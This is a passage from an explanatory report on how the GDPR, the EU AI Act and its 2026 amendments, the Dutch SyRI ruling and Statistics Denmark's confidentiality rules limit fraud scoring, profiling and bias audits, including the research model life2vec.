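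The court accepted that preventing benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. It objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state had not published the risk model or the indicators, and it did not automatically tell people that it had processed their data or produced a report about them. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk that the system would connect fraud with low income or a migration background, and without access to the model it could not tell whether this had happened.

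The court did not decide whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under Article 22, and it did not find the system inaccurate. The ruling therefore doesn't prohibit fraud scores, but it requires a law with enough safeguards and enough openness for people and courts to test the scores. The state did not appeal.

### The AI Act and its changed dates

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems by their use and bans some uses outright, including social scoring. An organisation may not use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

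This matters for linked registers because they are designed to combine data from different contexts. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. Using undeclared wages to check a means-tested benefit would be legally much safer. Many cases fall between these two and are harder to judge, such as using hospital records to predict benefit fraud.

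The Act classes other uses as high-risk and allows them under conditions. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A model that only selects claimants for a fraud check is harder to classify, because it is used before any benefit is reclaimed. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and public bodies that use one must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

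These obligations were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as benefits and credit | 2 December 2027 |
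| The same rules for systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, an agency that scores benefit claimants is subject to the GDPR and the ban on social scoring, but not yet to the high-risk rules. If the agency starts using a system before December 2027 and does not change the system significantly, it has until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules.

The permission to use sensitive data addresses a problem for auditors such as Holstege and colleagues, who could not get individual data on students' origin. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion or health. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users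 of other AI systems.

The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation restricts re-use, pseudonymises the data and controls who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

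Some of these conditions could get in the way of a good audit. An agency might conclude that it can't share the data with a university, and one that deletes the data after a correction will have to collect them again to see whether the bias has returned. Because researchers in the Dutch student-grant audit made estimates from grouped statistics, a cautious lawyer could argue that other data were effective, even though the estimates were imprecise. Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a also allows organisations to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

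Income and occupation are not sensitive categories under the GDPR, so an agency needs no such exception to compare error rates by income or job. The status of data on origin is less clear. Under the Danish guidance, data are sensitive if an authority can infer sensitive information from them with a high degree of certainty, or intends to infer it. An auditor who uses birthplace to study ethnicity would probably need to meet the exception's conditions.

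### Models for research only

life2vec is under stricter limits than these laws alone would impose. Savcisens and colleagues built it on Statistics Denmark's servers, and Statistics Denmark's rules prohibit anyone from using the model for automated decisions about individuals or for profiling. The model card adds that the researchers did not intend it for judgements about specific people or for deployment in government or private institutions.

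The prohibition follows from a general rule about statistical data. Statistics Denmark's *Data Confidentiality Policy* (2024) allows researchers to link registers freely for statistics and science, but never for administrative, legal or tax purposes or to check on individuals. It cites a GDPR recital under which neither the personal data nor the statistical result may support a decision about a particular person. In practice, researchers also see serial numbers that differ between projects instead of personal identity numbers, so even if a job centre obtained a life2vec score, it would not know whose it was.

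The Danish parliament can make exceptions to the rule that protects Danes from decisions based on research data, and it has done so twice. One law requires Statistics Denmark to supply data for calculating employers' contributions to a training fund. Another requires data on how long people have worked, which the authorities use to decide who may retire early. Statistics Denmark pointed out in both cases that this conflicted with the purposes in data protection rules, but it still has to comply. The protection is therefore strong in practice but depends on future legislation.

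Researchers are also allowed to take aggregate findings, including regression results, out of the secure system. If someone published an equation like the Austrian one, an agency could apply it to claimants using its own records, without Statistics Denmark's data. The recital would still seem to forbid using that result against a particular person, but that would be hard to enforce. Datatilsynet treats development and use as separate purposes, so an authority that builds a tool as research and later wants to use it on patients or claimants needs a new legal basis. The requirements are usually stricter for use, because mistakes then have consequences.

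Savcisens and colleagues write that aggregate statistics from life2vec may guide policy, but that its predictions should first be audited for fairness between demographic groups, using measures that suit the purpose, and checked to make sure they can be explained. They expected the AI Act to require such audits soon. The Act seems unlikely to require them while life2vec remains a research model, because it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended law).

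An audit would probably have to take place on the same servers. Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results* require at least three people in each cell of a table before it can be exported, and five for some registers. Suppose the test data include 500 people from one country, eight of whom died, and the model predicted six of the deaths. The auditor could not export the number of missed deaths, which is two, or any figures from which a reader could work it out. Merging the group with a larger one would solve the confidentiality problem, but it could hide the difference the auditor was looking for.
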